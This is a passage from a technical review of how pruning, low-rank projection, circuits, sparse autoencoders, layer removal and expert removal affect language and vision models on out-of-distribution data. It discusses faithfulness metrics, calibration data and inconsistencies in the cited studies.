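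The imbalance arises partly because networks learn easy features first. When Lampinen and colleagues taught the network the hard feature before the easy one, the difference in variance shrank but did not disappear. A network can also compute a hard feature in several ways, which spreads the feature's signal over more directions.

Rare features also explain less variance. In another experiment, features present in 10% of the training examples explained less than equally difficult features present in 50%. Some of this difference is arithmetic, because a feature that shifts the activity by a fixed amount s in a share p of examples adds variance of p(1 − p)s², which is 0.25s² at 50% and 0.09s² at 10%. At 0.2%, the share of clear counterexamples to word overlap in MNLI, it would be 0.002s², less than 1% of the figure for a balanced feature. An SVD fitted to MNLI could therefore easily discard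 a feature that BERT needs only for those counterexamples, much as keeping a head that matters only for them does little to improve the objective in mask training.

Hard features don't always have low variance, though. Some image networks that learned to classify colour, texture and shape represented shape most strongly, although they learned it most slowly. With one common training method and moderate dropout (switching off random units during training), the small network also represented the hard feature slightly more strongly than the easy one.

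The experiment also differs from the bracket study in that the small network had to report the hard feature for every example, so losing it would show up immediately on ID data. A generalisation gap requires a feature that the model rarely needs on ID data. The experiment shows that a feature can be essential yet carry little variance, but not that the bracket or code models lost such a feature. Lampinen and colleagues offer it only as a possible basis for the bracket results.

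### Separating the causes

A compression study from November 2026 tackles two related problems one at a time. Li, Shao and Chen (2026), in *TraceKV*, compressed models that answer questions about images by reasoning in writing. They halved the number of dimensions in the stored keys and in the values, the vectors that a head averages. Their starting point was a projection fitted to the images and questions alone, which they improved in three steps. The table gives the average accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model on three sets of questions:

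| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full model | 69.4% |
| Projection fitted to images and questions | 58.4% |
| Also fitted to the model's own written reasoning | 62.1% |
| Errors weighted by their estimated effect on predictions | 63.7% |
| Directions also chosen by their estimated effect on predictions | 66.6% |

More representative data recover 3.7 of the 11 points lost. The other two steps recover another 4.5 points by giving priority to whatever affects the model's predictions most, instead of treating all errors of the same size alike. Both problems therefore contribute in this model. The last step is the closest to a test of the low-variance explanation, because it can keep a low-variance direction if the predictions depend on it. But it also allows some layers to keep more dimensions than others, which may account for part of the gain.

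The choice of sample also mattered in a direct comparison. The starting projection was originally fitted to ScienceQA, a set of school science questions. Fitting it instead to MathVista, a set of mathematical questions about images, raised accuracy on MathVista from 54.6% to 59.6% and lowered accuracy on ScienceQA from 82.8% to 81.7%.

They also measured how far the compressed model's predictions diverged from the full model's. The final version diverged least, even though it approximated many of the vectors for the images less accurately than before. A less accurate copy of the vectors can therefore give predictions closer to the full model's if its errors have less effect on the output.

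### Lost agreement and lost accuracy

Of the three simplifications, the SVD projection is the most like pruning, because clustering and one-hot attention don't remove any weights. If W is the matrix that produces a head's queries, the rank-r version can replace it with the smaller matrix V_rᵀW, and the key matrix can be reduced in the same way. This amounts to rotating the head's dimensions so that the main directions come first and then removing the rest, which is a form of structured pruning inside a head.

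The methods also choose what to keep in different ways. SVD approximates the keys and queries without regard to the predictions. Bhaskar and colleagues trained their masks to reproduce BERT's predictions, and Du and colleagues pruned while training on the correct labels. All three methods used ID data and led to larger losses on OOD data.

But the BERT studies mostly report lost accuracy, while the results on seen and unseen structures and on code measure lost agreement with the full model. If the full model is always right, the two losses are the same, because every changed answer is a mistake. If it is often wrong, agreement is a poor guide to accuracy. For example, the lowest agreement for repeated words was 61%. If the full model were right on 40% of cases, a simplified model with that level of agreement could be right on anything from 1% to 79%. The results for code therefore don't show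 that simplification made the model worse at completing code in other languages.

The rank-8 result most resembles the losses in BERT, because the full model often answers correctly where the simplified one fails. The one-hot result is more like Bhaskar and colleagues' subnetwork 5, which beat the full BERT by 17 points on clauses under *if* and so must have answered at least 17% of those sentences differently. The higher score is an improvement for someone who wants to use the pruned model, but someone studying it to find out where the original will fail would get a wrong prediction on each sentence the two answer differently.

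## Circuits and sparse autoencoders outside the data they were fitted on

A projection fitted to in-distribution data can discard directions that a model needs on other data. Circuits and sparse autoencoders, two popular interpretability tools, carry the same risk. A *circuit* is a subnetwork chosen to explain one behaviour, such as adding two numbers. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) rewrites a network's internal vectors as a few active features, each ideally representing one recognisable concept, without removing any of the network. Researchers fit both to a dataset and judge them by how well they can replace the original network or vectors.

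### How researchers score a circuit

*Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) treats a model as a set of components (attention heads and feed-forward blocks) joined by edges, which carry one component's output to a later one. GPT-2 Small has 32,491 edges, and the two larger models in the study, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, have roughly a million each. The method estimates how much each edge affects the answer for every example in a dataset, averages these scores over the dataset, and keeps the top 5% of edges as the circuit. The weights stay fixed. Edges outside the circuit carry values from a counterfactual prompt, which changes the clue to the answer, rather than the average values used in mean ablation.

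The faithfulness of a circuit C is

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅)),

where m is the lead of the correct answer over wrong ones in the model's raw scores, G is the full model, and ∅ is the model with every edge replaced. Suppose the lead is 5 in the full model, −1 with everything replaced and 2 in the circuit. Faithfulness is then (2 + 1)/(5 + 1) = 0.5, although the circuit still prefers the right answer. A score above 1 means that the circuit favours the right answer more strongly than the full model does, which is also a departure from the full model.

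### Circuits for variants of one task

The study uses four tasks:

| Task | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to | Mary |
| Entity binding | The key is in box A, the rose is in box B. Box A contains the | key |
| Arithmetic | 10 + 50 = | 60 |
| Sequence completion | Tom Ann Sam Tom Ann Sam Tom Ann | Sam |

Rai and colleagues made 32 variants of these tasks, changing the number of people or boxes, the wording, or the kind of name. They used 600 prompts to find each variant's circuit and 200 others to test it. They then paired variants that differ in one respect and tested each variant's circuit on the other's prompts. They counted a transfer as a failure if the transferred circuit scored lower than that other variant's own circuit by more than a noise threshold, which they estimated by resampling the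 test prompts.

| Task | Transfers both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Arithmetic | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Fewer than a third of the 136 pairs transfer in both directions. Of these 136 pairs, 101 come from entity binding, so the totals mostly reflect that task.

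One of the largest failures occurs in Qwen2.5-7B, on prompts that list eight items in eight boxes. On questions about the eighth item, the circuit fitted to those questions scores 0.93, while the circuit fitted to questions about the first item scores 0.27. (The paper's text describes this as one circuit falling from 0.93 to 0.27, but its full results show that the first-item circuit scores 0.80 on its own questions.) The full model answers accurately regardless of position, with 96% correct on questions about the first item and 99% on those about the seventh.

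In the other direction, the eighth-item circuit scores 1.22 on first-item questions. This overshoots the full model but counts as a successful transfer, because the test only detects shortfalls. The rule can also count a good match as a failure. On third-item questions, the eighth-item circuit scores 0.96 and the third-item circuit 1.08. The borrowed circuit is closer to the full model, yet this pair is one of the seven that fail both ways. The counts therefore measure how often a borrowed circuit is weaker than a variant's own, which is not quite the same as how often it departs from the full model.

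Some of the one-way failures may also be due to chance in which prompts were used to find the circuits. Two circuits found from separate halves of the same variant's prompts share 58% of the edges that appear in either. The median overlap is 55% for pairs that transfer one way, 54% for pairs that transfer both ways and 45% for pairs that transfer neither way. The noise threshold accounts for the choice of test prompts but not for the choice of prompts used to find the circuits.

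The change from names to labels such as "Person X" is stronger evidence, because circuits transfer poorly in both directions in all three models. In GPT-2, the circuit for names scores 0.56 on labels, compared with 0.83 for the labels' own circuit. The circuit for labels scores 0.60 on names, compared with 0.73 for the names' own circuit.

A circuit can also do better than its model on new data. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) describes a test of a well-known GPT-2 circuit for the indirect-object task on two new kinds of prompt. Under the accepted account of how the circuit works, it should fail on both. The full model's performance dropped, but the circuit's stayed high. The one-hot version of the bracket model also did better than its original on new data.

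Picking the circuit with the best faithfulness score doesn't reliably give the best performance on held-out data. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares circuits of the same size that one search method found with different seeds, and in some pairs the more faithful circuit does worse on held-out data. In one setting, the more faithful circuit in those pairs performed an average of 11.75 points worse.

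### Why one circuit can fit two tasks

Rai and colleagues also fitted circuits to equal mixtures of two tasks. The table gives faithfulness for arithmetic and entity binding in Llama-3.1-8B:

| Circuit fitted to | On arithmetic | On entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The two single-task circuits are nearly useless on each other's task, but the mixed circuit does well on both because its edges are chosen by their average score over the mixture. An edge that scores 8 on arithmetic and 0 on entity binding averages 4, so it still ranks above an edge that scores 1 on both. The top 5% can therefore include the important edges for each task. In this mixed circuit, 28% of the edges occur in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the arithmetic circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither.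 Across all the mixtures, 88 to 99% of the edges come from at least one of the single-task circuits.

This doesn't always happen. With a cruder estimate of the edge scores, the mixed circuit for the same two tasks scored 0.71 on arithmetic but only 0.08 on entity binding. Still, it happens often enough that high faithfulness on a dataset is poor evidence that the model handles the whole dataset in one way.

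A circuit fitted to an average over mixed data keeps a behaviour only if that behaviour is common enough in the data. In GPT-2, a circuit fitted to sequence completion alone scores −0.47 on the indirect-object task. When indirect-object prompts make up 30% of the data, the circuit reaches 88% of the faithfulness of one fitted to that task alone, and at 40% it is equally faithful. Edges that matter only for the rare MNLI examples where word overlap predicts the wrong label would therefore be easy to lose, just as heads that matter only for those examples are easy to lose in mask training.

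Rai and colleagues propose grouping examples with similar edge scores before looking for circuits. For the seven pairs that failed both ways, this mostly separated the two variants, and in four cases the resulting circuits clearly covered different variants. Random grouping produced such a split in two cases. For the other pairs, grouping by edge scores was not consistently better than random grouping.

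Circuits seem less specific to a task when they are removed from the model than when they are run alone. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) found circuits of attention heads and feed-forward blocks for six tasks in five models. Removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by about as much as removing another task's circuit did. This is compatible with the results from running circuits alone, because removing a circuit also takes away parts that other tasks share, while running it alone leaves out whatever else those tasks need.

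### Keeping only the stable parts

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, try to make circuits depend less on the exact dataset. They run an existing search method on many random subsamples of the data and keep a part only if it appears in more than a share τ of the resulting circuits. If each subsample drops every example with probability p, their theorem guarantees, with high confidence, that a part which passes stays in the circuit after up to

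r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

additions, deletions or replacements in the dataset. With τ = 0.95 and p = 0.9, for example, r is 5.

In one image classifier, the circuit for "African crocodile" kept neurons that respond to teeth and dropped some that respond to a bird. On shifted image sets, these circuits were up to 56% more accurate than ordinary ones and used up to 41% fewer neurons. (The language experiments test circuit size and accuracy on standard tasks, not on shifted data.)

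The method should work well when the misleading cue appears in only a few examples, as the bird does. It may not help with MNLI. There, parts that serve the word-overlap heuristic would look stable across subsamples, while parts needed only for the counterexamples could show up in some subsamples but not others, and so be dropped.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an internal vector x into a much longer list of features z, and the decoder rebuilds the vector from them:

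z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec.

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|z_i|, where the first term penalises errors in rebuilding x and the second pushes most features to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction one feature adds to x̂, and together the columns form the *dictionary*.

There are two common ways to judge the result. One is to put x̂ in place of x, let the model carry on, and see how much worse it predicts the next word. *SAEBench* (2025) gives the usual score, which has the same form as circuit faithfulness:

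loss recovered = (H* − H₀) / (H_orig − H₀).

Here H_orig is the model's ordinary loss, H* its loss with the rebuilt vectors, and H₀ its loss with zeros in their place. Comparing these losses measures how far the model departs from the original. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the loss of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 rises from 2.88 to 2.96 with rebuilt vectors. These losses come from ordinary validation text, so they don't show how well the SAE performs on shifted data.

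The other way is to train a small classifier, or *probe*, on the features and compare it with a probe trained on the original vectors. This shows whether the features contain the information needed to predict a label, but not whether the model would behave the same with the rebuilt vectors, because the comparison doesn't use the model's output. All the OOD results below come from probes, though the study with synthetic data also compares the features with the true concepts.

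### Features that fail to transfer

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, 2025) trained probes on Gemma 2 and tested them on eight shifted datasets, some in another language and some with altered names. Probes on SAE features often generalised worse than logistic regression on the model's original activation vectors. Some of the chosen features were plainly irrelevant. For example, one of the top eight for spotting the phrase "living room" responded to objects and materials from scientific experiments. On this task and one other, keeping only the feature that a language model rated most relevant improved the OOD score slightly.

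Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, looked for a more abstract feature, whether a question is answerable. They used SAEs with about 131,000 features for two layers of Gemma 2. They used 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a set of passages with questions, to search for the single features that best separate answerable from unanswerable questions. In the later layer, the best features reached about 80% accuracy on SQuAD, and a linear probe on the original vectors reached about 90%.

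They then tested the same features and probes on four other datasets. Several features and the linear probe did well on equations, where a question is unanswerable if it contains an undefined variable. A few features matched the linear probe on another set of passages with questions. Features did badly on yes/no questions, and the linear probe did badly on questions about the ages of celebrities and invented people. The linear probe's out-of-distribution accuracy also varied a lot with the SQuAD sample it was trained on. Combining up to five features helped on SQuAD but generally did not beat the best single feature on the other datasets.

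Heindrich and colleagues mainly blame the search. When they searched on each dataset separately, they found a feature with over 80% accuracy every time, but the search on SQuAD had missed these features. This doesn't show that the SAE has a general answerability feature. For example, a feature that responds to famous names would separate the celebrity questions but be useless for equations. Heindrich and colleagues also suspect that SAE training tends to split a complex concept into several narrower features, which a better search could not undo.

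### New combinations of known concepts

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) used synthetic data, so the true concepts were known. In a typical setting, each example activates 10 of 100 concepts, and a random matrix compresses them into a vector of 47 numbers. The label depends only on whether the first concept exceeds 0.5. In the training data, that concept appears only alongside concepts from the first half of the list, and in the OOD test only alongside concepts from the second half. A classifier that relies on the concepts that accompanied the first one in training will therefore fail the OOD test.

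FISTA, an algorithm that works out the features of each input from scratch, reached about 97% OOD accuracy when given the true dictionary, with anywhere from 50 to 10,000 concepts, so the task is solvable. SAEs did much worse, and recovered the concepts less well on OOD than on in-distribution data.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested whether the SAE's encoder or its dictionary was at fault by keeping the dictionary and replacing the encoder with FISTA. This barely helped, and the correlation between the recovered and true concepts stayed between about 0.15 and 0.4. When FISTA used a dictionary from an older learning method, the correlation was 0.75 to 0.95, though it fell to about 0.3 with 10,000 concepts. They also criticise the encoder for learning which concepts usually occur together, but these results suggest that the main problem was the dictionary, many of whose directions were wrong.

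One kind of SAE, which keeps only a fixed number of the largest features, was an exception. With 100 concepts, it reached a correlation of 0.87 on the OOD data, but this advantage disappeared with 5,000 concepts.

It is uncertain how far this carries over to language models, whose true concepts nobody knows. On eight text-classification tasks with Gemma 2 2B, probes averaged 95.8% with the older dictionary method, 95.6% with the original vectors and 94.6% with SAE features. This is the expected order, but the tests were in-distribution. Barin-Pacela and colleagues note that no public benchmark holds out known combinations of concepts in natural text.

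### Better results on some images

Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, report that SAE features improve OOD generalisation. They trained SAEs and linear classifiers on ImageNet, using the output vectors of three image models, and tested the classifiers on four shifted sets with the same labels. Each cell gives accuracy with the original vectors, then with SAE features:

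| Test images | DINOv2 | CLIP | ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (ID) | 83.2% → 83.8% | 79.7% → 81.9% | 80.1% → 78.3% |
| New photographs | 75.0% → 75.5% | 70.2% → 72.5% | 68.6% → 66.4% |
| Sketches | 62.2% → 63.4% | 53.5% → 53.8% | 28.8% → 25.4% |
| Hard photographs | 58.2% → 61.8% | 42.1% → 39.6% | 5.0% → 2.6% |
| Art and cartoons | 75.2% → 66.3% | 57.5% → 55.8% | 27.3% → 23.2% |

SAE features do better than the original vectors under some kinds of shift, but not in general. They do better in five of the twelve OOD comparisons, three of them with DINOv2. But DINOv2 loses 9 points on art and cartoons. Averaged over the four shifted sets, SAE features do slightly worse than the original vectors for DINOv2 and CLIP, and 3 points worse for ResNet.

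Olson and colleagues suggest that training the SAE on ImageNet makes the classes easier for a linear classifier to separate. The SAE also has eight times as many features as the original vectors have dimensions, which could help. But the extra width doesn't seem to be enough by itself, since SAEs trained without the sparsity penalty did only about as well as the original vectors.

The contrast with the language studies may come more from how the classifiers used the features than from the use of images. Olson and colleagues gave theirs every feature and 1.2 million labelled images. Heindrich and colleagues had to pick one feature, or at most five, from about 131,000 using 2,000 examples, so a bad choice could make the classifier perform poorly even if the SAE had kept the information.

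## Layer removal and calibrated pruning in billion-parameter models

Engineers usually prune a model with billions of parameters so they can run the smaller model, whereas researchers mostly use circuits and sparse autoencoders to study a model. Some of the models in this section are fine-tuned for one task, so the fine-tuning data give a rough idea of what is in-distribution. The others are general-purpose models whose training data are largely unknown, so "shifted" can only mean different from the data used for pruning.

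The most favourable result for pruning comes from fine-tuned models. Sharma, Naim and colleagues (2026) report in *TAPIOCA* that removing whole layers raises accuracy on shifted tasks but never on the task a model was trained for.

### Removing one layer at a time

A transformer layer adds an update Δ to the vectors that pass through it:

h_{ℓ+1} = h_ℓ + Δ_ℓ(h_ℓ).

Removing layer ℓ sets Δ_ℓ to zero, so the next layer receives h_ℓ unchanged. Naim, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *TELL-TALE*, introduced a greedy way of choosing which layers to remove, called TALE:

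1. Remove each layer in turn and score each of the resulting models on a validation set.
2. Delete the layer whose removal gives the best score.
3. Repeat with the smaller model, and stop when no further deletion improves the score.

(The original version keeps removing layers until accuracy is 8% below the full model's, then picks the best model it produced along the way.) The remaining weights never change. In a 32-layer model, removing five layers means comparing 177 candidates, including the 27 tested to confirm that a sixth deletion would not help.

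Choosing which of 32 layers to keep provides at most 32 bits of information, so it can hardly give the model a new skill. But the best of 177 scores on a small validation set is likely to be a bit too high by chance.

### A regression model with a known training range

Sharma and colleagues began with a model whose training distribution they knew exactly. They trained a 12-layer transformer to continue a list of points on a straight line. Each prompt contains pairs (x, ax + b) followed by a new x, and the model has to predict the matching value. In training, a and b lay between −1 and 1. The shifted tests draw them from wider ranges:

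| Range of a and b | Full model's mean squared error | Error after removal, relative to full model | Layers removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 (ID) | 0.000008 | 1.00 | none |
| −1.5 to 1.5 | 0.0017 | 1.00 | none |
| −2 to 2 | 0.0405 | 0.85 | 7, 11 |
| −3 to 3 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 7, 10, 11 |
| −10 to 10 | 33.8 | 0.93 | 6, 10, 11, 12 |

With in-distribution validation data, every deletion made the model worse. With data from the range −2 to 2, removing two layers lowered the error from 0.0405 to 0.0344. But on the training range, the pruned model's error was 0.0118, almost 1,500 times the full model's.

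A quarter of the lines in the wider range have both coefficients inside the training range. Allowing for these, we estimate that the error on the remaining lines fell by just over a fifth, from about 0.054 to 0.042.

The improvement from pruning is small compared with the error added by the shift. The full model's error is about 5,000 times larger on the range −2 to 2 than on the training range, and the pruned model's is about 4,300 times larger. At the widest range, both models do little better than always answering zero. That would give an expected error of 44.4, compared with 33.8 for the full model and about 31 for the pruned one.

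A model trained with a different optimiser gave similar results for ranges of −3 to 3 and wider. At −2 to 2, its pruned version was 2% worse than the full model.

### Fine-tuned models with 8 and 120 billion parameters

Sharma and colleagues then fine-tuned two language models, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS 120B, on written solutions to mathematical problems, and fine-tuned separate versions on code. They used TALE separately for each test. MMLU consists of four-option exam questions, and BoolQ consists of yes/no questions about a passage.

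| Fine-tuned on | Tested on | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-OSS 120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | MATH500 (ID) | 87.5% → 87.5% | 94.0% → 94.0% |
| Mathematics | MMLU mathematics | 36.7% → 44.1% | 47.0% → 54.0% |
| Mathematics | BoolQ | 83.7% → 86.7% | 93.0% → 94.0% |
| Code | Code Alpaca (ID) | 55.0% → 51.0% | 81.0% → 78.0% |
| Code | MMLU mathematics | 43.0% → 45.4% | 41.0% → 44.6% |
| Code | MMLU high-school computer science | 74.0% → 78.0% | 85.0% → 88.0% |
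| Code | MMLU college computer science | 53.0% → 61.0% | 78.0% → 81.0% |

Accuracy rises on every shifted test but not on either fine-tuning task. However, the paper's text and table are inconsistent about what some of these numbers measure.

The text describes the rise from 36.7% to 44.1% first as a result on the whole of MMLU and later as a result on its high-school mathematics questions. The second description is probably right, because that subject has 270 test questions and the scores match 99 and 119 correct answers, a gain of 20. A single score on a set this small has a standard error of about 3 points, though the difference between two versions of one model is less noisy than it would be for unrelated models, because they answer many questions alike. If the same questions were used both to choose the layers and to report the score, some of the gain is luck.

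For GPT-OSS, the table lists MATH500 as the in-distribution test, but the text lists MMLU mathematics. If the text is right, the same questions are in-distribution for one model and out-of-distribution for the other. The table also marks the Code Alpaca results as cases where no deletion helped, yet the scores fall by 3 and 4 points. A model that keeps all its layers should keep its score, so these may be the scores after the least harmful deletion.

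Earlier results from Naim and colleagues conflict with the claim that removal doesn't help on the fine-tuning task. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on each of several tasks, then used TALE to remove layers for that same task. On Winogrande, a set of two-option commonsense puzzles, accuracy rose from 85.0% to 86.7% with seven layers removed. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it rose from 42.7% to 50.9% with two removed. Sharma and colleagues don't explain the difference.

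### Better ability or better-formed answers?

The shift from MATH500 to MMLU changes the format as well as the questions. The model learned to write out solutions but must now pick one of four options. Llama scored lower on MMLU mathematics after fine-tuning on mathematics (36.7%) than after fine-tuning on code (43.0%), which is hard to explain by mathematical ability alone.

Naim and colleagues' results for models without extra fine-tuning also suggest that answer format matters. On a harder selection of GSM8K problems, removing one layer raised Llama's accuracy from 39% to 59%. When the prompt included eight worked examples, the full model scored 60.7% and no deletion helped. Examples mainly show a model how to set out its answer, and the deletion apparently fixed much the same problem. Lucie 7B scored 13% on MMLU without examples, well below the 25% expected from guessing, so it must often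 have failed to give a valid answer. Removing eight layers raised its score to 54%.

Sharma and colleagues scored their fine-tuned models by comparing the probabilities of the listed options, so invalid answers can't explain those gains. But a model can still tend to favour one option, and removing a layer can change that tendency. Repeating the tests with examples in the prompt would help to show whether such a change explains the gains.

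### Choosing layers with data from the shifted task

The BERT studies mostly fitted their masks to in-distribution data. TALE chooses which layers to remove using labelled data from the shifted task. This adapts the model to that task, much like training masks on HANS, so a higher score afterwards doesn't show that pruning preserves generalisation.

The experiments also don't test the case that matters most for ordinary pruning, which is a model pruned on ID data and evaluated on shifted data. When Sharma and colleagues used ID data, TALE either removed nothing or found no deletion that helped, so they had no such model to test. Someone who needs a smaller model would have to remove a fixed number of layers anyway, choosing those that do the least harm on ID data, and it is unknown how this would affect performance on the shifted tasks.

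Tests on tasks that were not used to select the layers are more informative. In the regression model, the benefit transferred, but only to larger shifts of the same kind. Removing layers chosen on the ranges −2 to 2 and −3 to 3 also lowered the error on every range from −4 to 4 up to −10 to 10, to between 82% and 93% of the full model's error.

In Llama, accuracy on high-school computer science rose from 66% to 68% with the layers chosen for high-school mathematics. MMLU has 100 test questions in that subject, so the gain is two questions. Sharma and colleagues call this model the baseline Llama. If they mean the version without mathematical fine-tuning, neither subject is clearly out-of-distribution for that model.

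Transfer to less similar tasks seems doubtful because TALE removes different layers for different tasks. In Naim and colleagues' experiments with Llama, it removed layer 3 for GSM8K, layer 21 for MMLU and five layers from 19 onwards for a set of easy science questions. Removing early layers brought accuracy on commonsense tasks close to zero, even though removing layer 3 helped with mathematics. The criterion for choosing layers also matters, since removing the two that least changed the model's internal vectors lowered accuracy on the science questions from 79.5% to 58.5%.

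### Do the removed layers distort the representations?

Sharma and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. Training adapts each layer to vectors with typical lengths, distances and directions of variation. Shifted inputs produce vectors outside this pattern, and some layers push them further away. Removing those layers brings the vectors closer to the pattern. The same layers are useful on ID data, so removing them hurts performance there.

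In the mathematics version of Llama, the distances between the last token's vector and the vectors of earlier tokens were larger for MMLU than for MATH500 from about layer 14 onwards. After layers 10, 21, 22, 24 and 25 were removed, the MMLU distances moved towards those for MATH500.

This could simply be because fewer layers produce smaller vectors. To rule that out, the researchers trained a regression model on coefficients between 1 and 2 and tested it on the range −1 to 1. According to the main text, pruning then increased the distances, which would support realignment, but according to the figure's caption, it decreased them. Unless this conflict is resolved, the experiment can't rule out the simpler explanation.

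A comparison of variances is more convincing. For each layer, they compared how the vectors vary on ID and on shifted inputs. They rescaled the space so that the ID vectors vary equally in all directions, and then measured the variance μ_j of the shifted vectors in each of d directions. Their measure of distortion is

S = (1/d) Σ_j |log μ_j|,

which is zero when the two sets vary in the same way. They used a regression model trained on x between 0 and 1 and tested it on x between −1 and 0. Removing its first layer lowered S at the end of the network from 0.642 to 0.521, and two halves of the ID data differed by about 0.13. The error fell by 43%. When they removed each of the twelve layers separately, the nine deletions that reduced the error all reduced the distortion, and the other three did neither. This is a close association, but in one small model. For the larger models, they had too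 few samples for the estimate to work.

They also ran two causal tests on Llama. In one, they multiplied a single layer's update by a factor α between 1 (unchanged) and 0 (removed). As α fell, accuracy rose from 36.7% to 38.9%, with one small reversal. This is a gain of six correct answers out of 270 questions. The gradual improvement suggests that the size of the update matters, not just the break in the network caused by removing the layer.

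In the other test, they kept the layer but tried to undo its effect. They fitted a matrix W that approximates what layer 24 does to the vectors from MMLU, and inserted its inverse right after the layer. The full model scored 36.0% in this test, the model without layer 24 scored 37.8%, and the model with the inverse scored 37.5%. Random rotations in the same place reduced accuracy to nearly chance. Inserting inverses for all five layers gained 3.1 points, compared with 7.4 for removing the layers, so the claim that the inverses largely restore the pruned model's accuracy is too strong.

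Neither test isolates the effect of the geometry. A map that cancels a layer should have about the same effect as deleting it, whatever makes the layer harmful. A better test would correct the distances or variances and leave the rest of the layer's output unchanged.

The clearest example of distortion also comes from a layer that TALE keeps. On MMLU's religion questions, layer 3 typically multiplied the length of a vector by 8.5, almost entirely along one direction. On mathematics questions the factor was 1.2. Layer 25, which TALE does remove, had a factor of only 1.09 on the religion questions. (Here Sharma and colleagues treat MMLU mathematics as close to the fine-tuning data, although it is their main out-of-distribution test elsewhere.)

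### Calibration data in general-purpose models

Most pruning of large models aims at a smaller model for general use. Fine-tuning a model with billions of parameters again after each round of pruning is expensive, so many methods instead run the model once on a small sample of text, the *calibration data*, and score its parts by how active they are. Wanda, for example, scores the weight W_ij that connects input j to output i as

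S_ij = |W_ij| · ‖X_j‖,

where ‖X_j‖ is the overall size of input j across the sample. A weight of 0.2 on an input of size 10 scores 2 and outranks a weight of 0.5 on an input of size 1. If the first input has size 1 on some other text, its weight scores only 0.2 there and becomes the one to prune.

The calibration data therefore have the same role as MNLI did when Bhaskar and colleagues trained their masks. Pruning can easily remove parts of the model that matter only for other kinds of text. However, the calibration sample need not resemble the training data, so a failure on a new kind of text shows only that the pruned model differs from the full model outside the calibration data.

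*GPrune-LLM* ranks the neurons in each feed-forward block of a large model by importance and measures how much the ranking depends on the text used to score them. The typical correlation between rankings was 0.98 for two samples of the same text, but fell to 0.62 when the text changed from Wikipedia articles to newspaper articles. Some neurons barely moved in the ranking, while others moved a long way.

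Calibrating on both Wikipedia and newspaper text did not by itself improve generalisation to other tasks. When one existing method, calibrated on Wikipedia alone, removed half of LLaMA2-7B, the pruned model averaged 45.7% on seven commonsense benchmarks. Three simple ways of adding the newspaper text improved the model's predictions of newspaper text but lowered the benchmark average to between 42.0% and 42.8%.

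*GPrune-LLM* groups neurons by how stable their rankings are, rescores the unreliable groups on whichever text gives more consistent rankings, and learns how much of each group to prune. With the same two texts, it raised the average to 47.2%. Applied to FLAP, a simpler method, it raised the average from 41.5% to 46.4%. Most of that gain, 3.4 of the 4.9 points, came from the extra training to learn how much to prune, without grouping neurons by stability. All these pruned models are still badly damaged, since the full model scores 62.9% on the seven benchmarks and guessing would average about 36%.

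### Removing experts

Many recent models, including GPT-OSS, are *mixtures of experts*. Each layer has many feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to a few of them. Experts take up memory even when they aren't used, so engineers would like to remove the unnecessary ones.

Ali, Bibi and colleagues (2026), in *What We Keep of What We Forget*, removed a quarter of the experts from three such models without retraining and replaced each one's output with its average, much as in mean ablation. With general web text as calibration data, the models kept 92 to 97% of their accuracy on nine multiple-choice tasks, or 79 to 93% of their lead over guessing. On GSM8K, where the model must write out a solution, they did far worse. Choosing the experts with GSM8K's training problems prevented the loss:

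| Model | Full model on GSM8K | Calibrated on general text | Calibrated on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 45.5% | 2.4% | 46.3% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 37.5% | 24.6% | 37.8% |
| Moonlight | 73.8% | 32.6% | 73.8% |

The three models therefore still had enough experts for GSM8K, but calibrating on general text had led to the wrong selection. At 50% sparsity, calibrating on GSM8K instead changed about a third of the experts chosen for removal, whereas using a fresh sample of general text changed only 4 to 6%.

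*OMP-MoE* (2026) reports similar results with calibration data from outside GSM8K. After calibration on another mathematics collection, the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored 89.8% on GSM8K with half its experts removed, compared with 89.1% for the full model. Evidently, calibration data of the same general kind as the test problems can be enough to preserve accuracy.

Choosing which experts to keep based on one task does not always hurt performance on others. Ali and colleagues also removed half of OLMoE's experts and sent their tokens to the remaining ones. The version calibrated on GSM8K averaged 54.0% on the nine multiple-choice tasks, compared with 51.5% for the version calibrated on general text and 66.8% for the full model. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, however, calibration on GSM8K lowered the multiple-choice average when average outputs replaced the missing experts.

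Other studies found that calibration data matter less. Salim, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning*, removed experts from the 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS. Calibrating in English alone preserved strong performance in seven languages, and varied text resembling pre-training data worked at least as well as text from the test distribution. They were trying to preserve general ability, which may depend less on the exact calibration sample than performance on one demanding task does.

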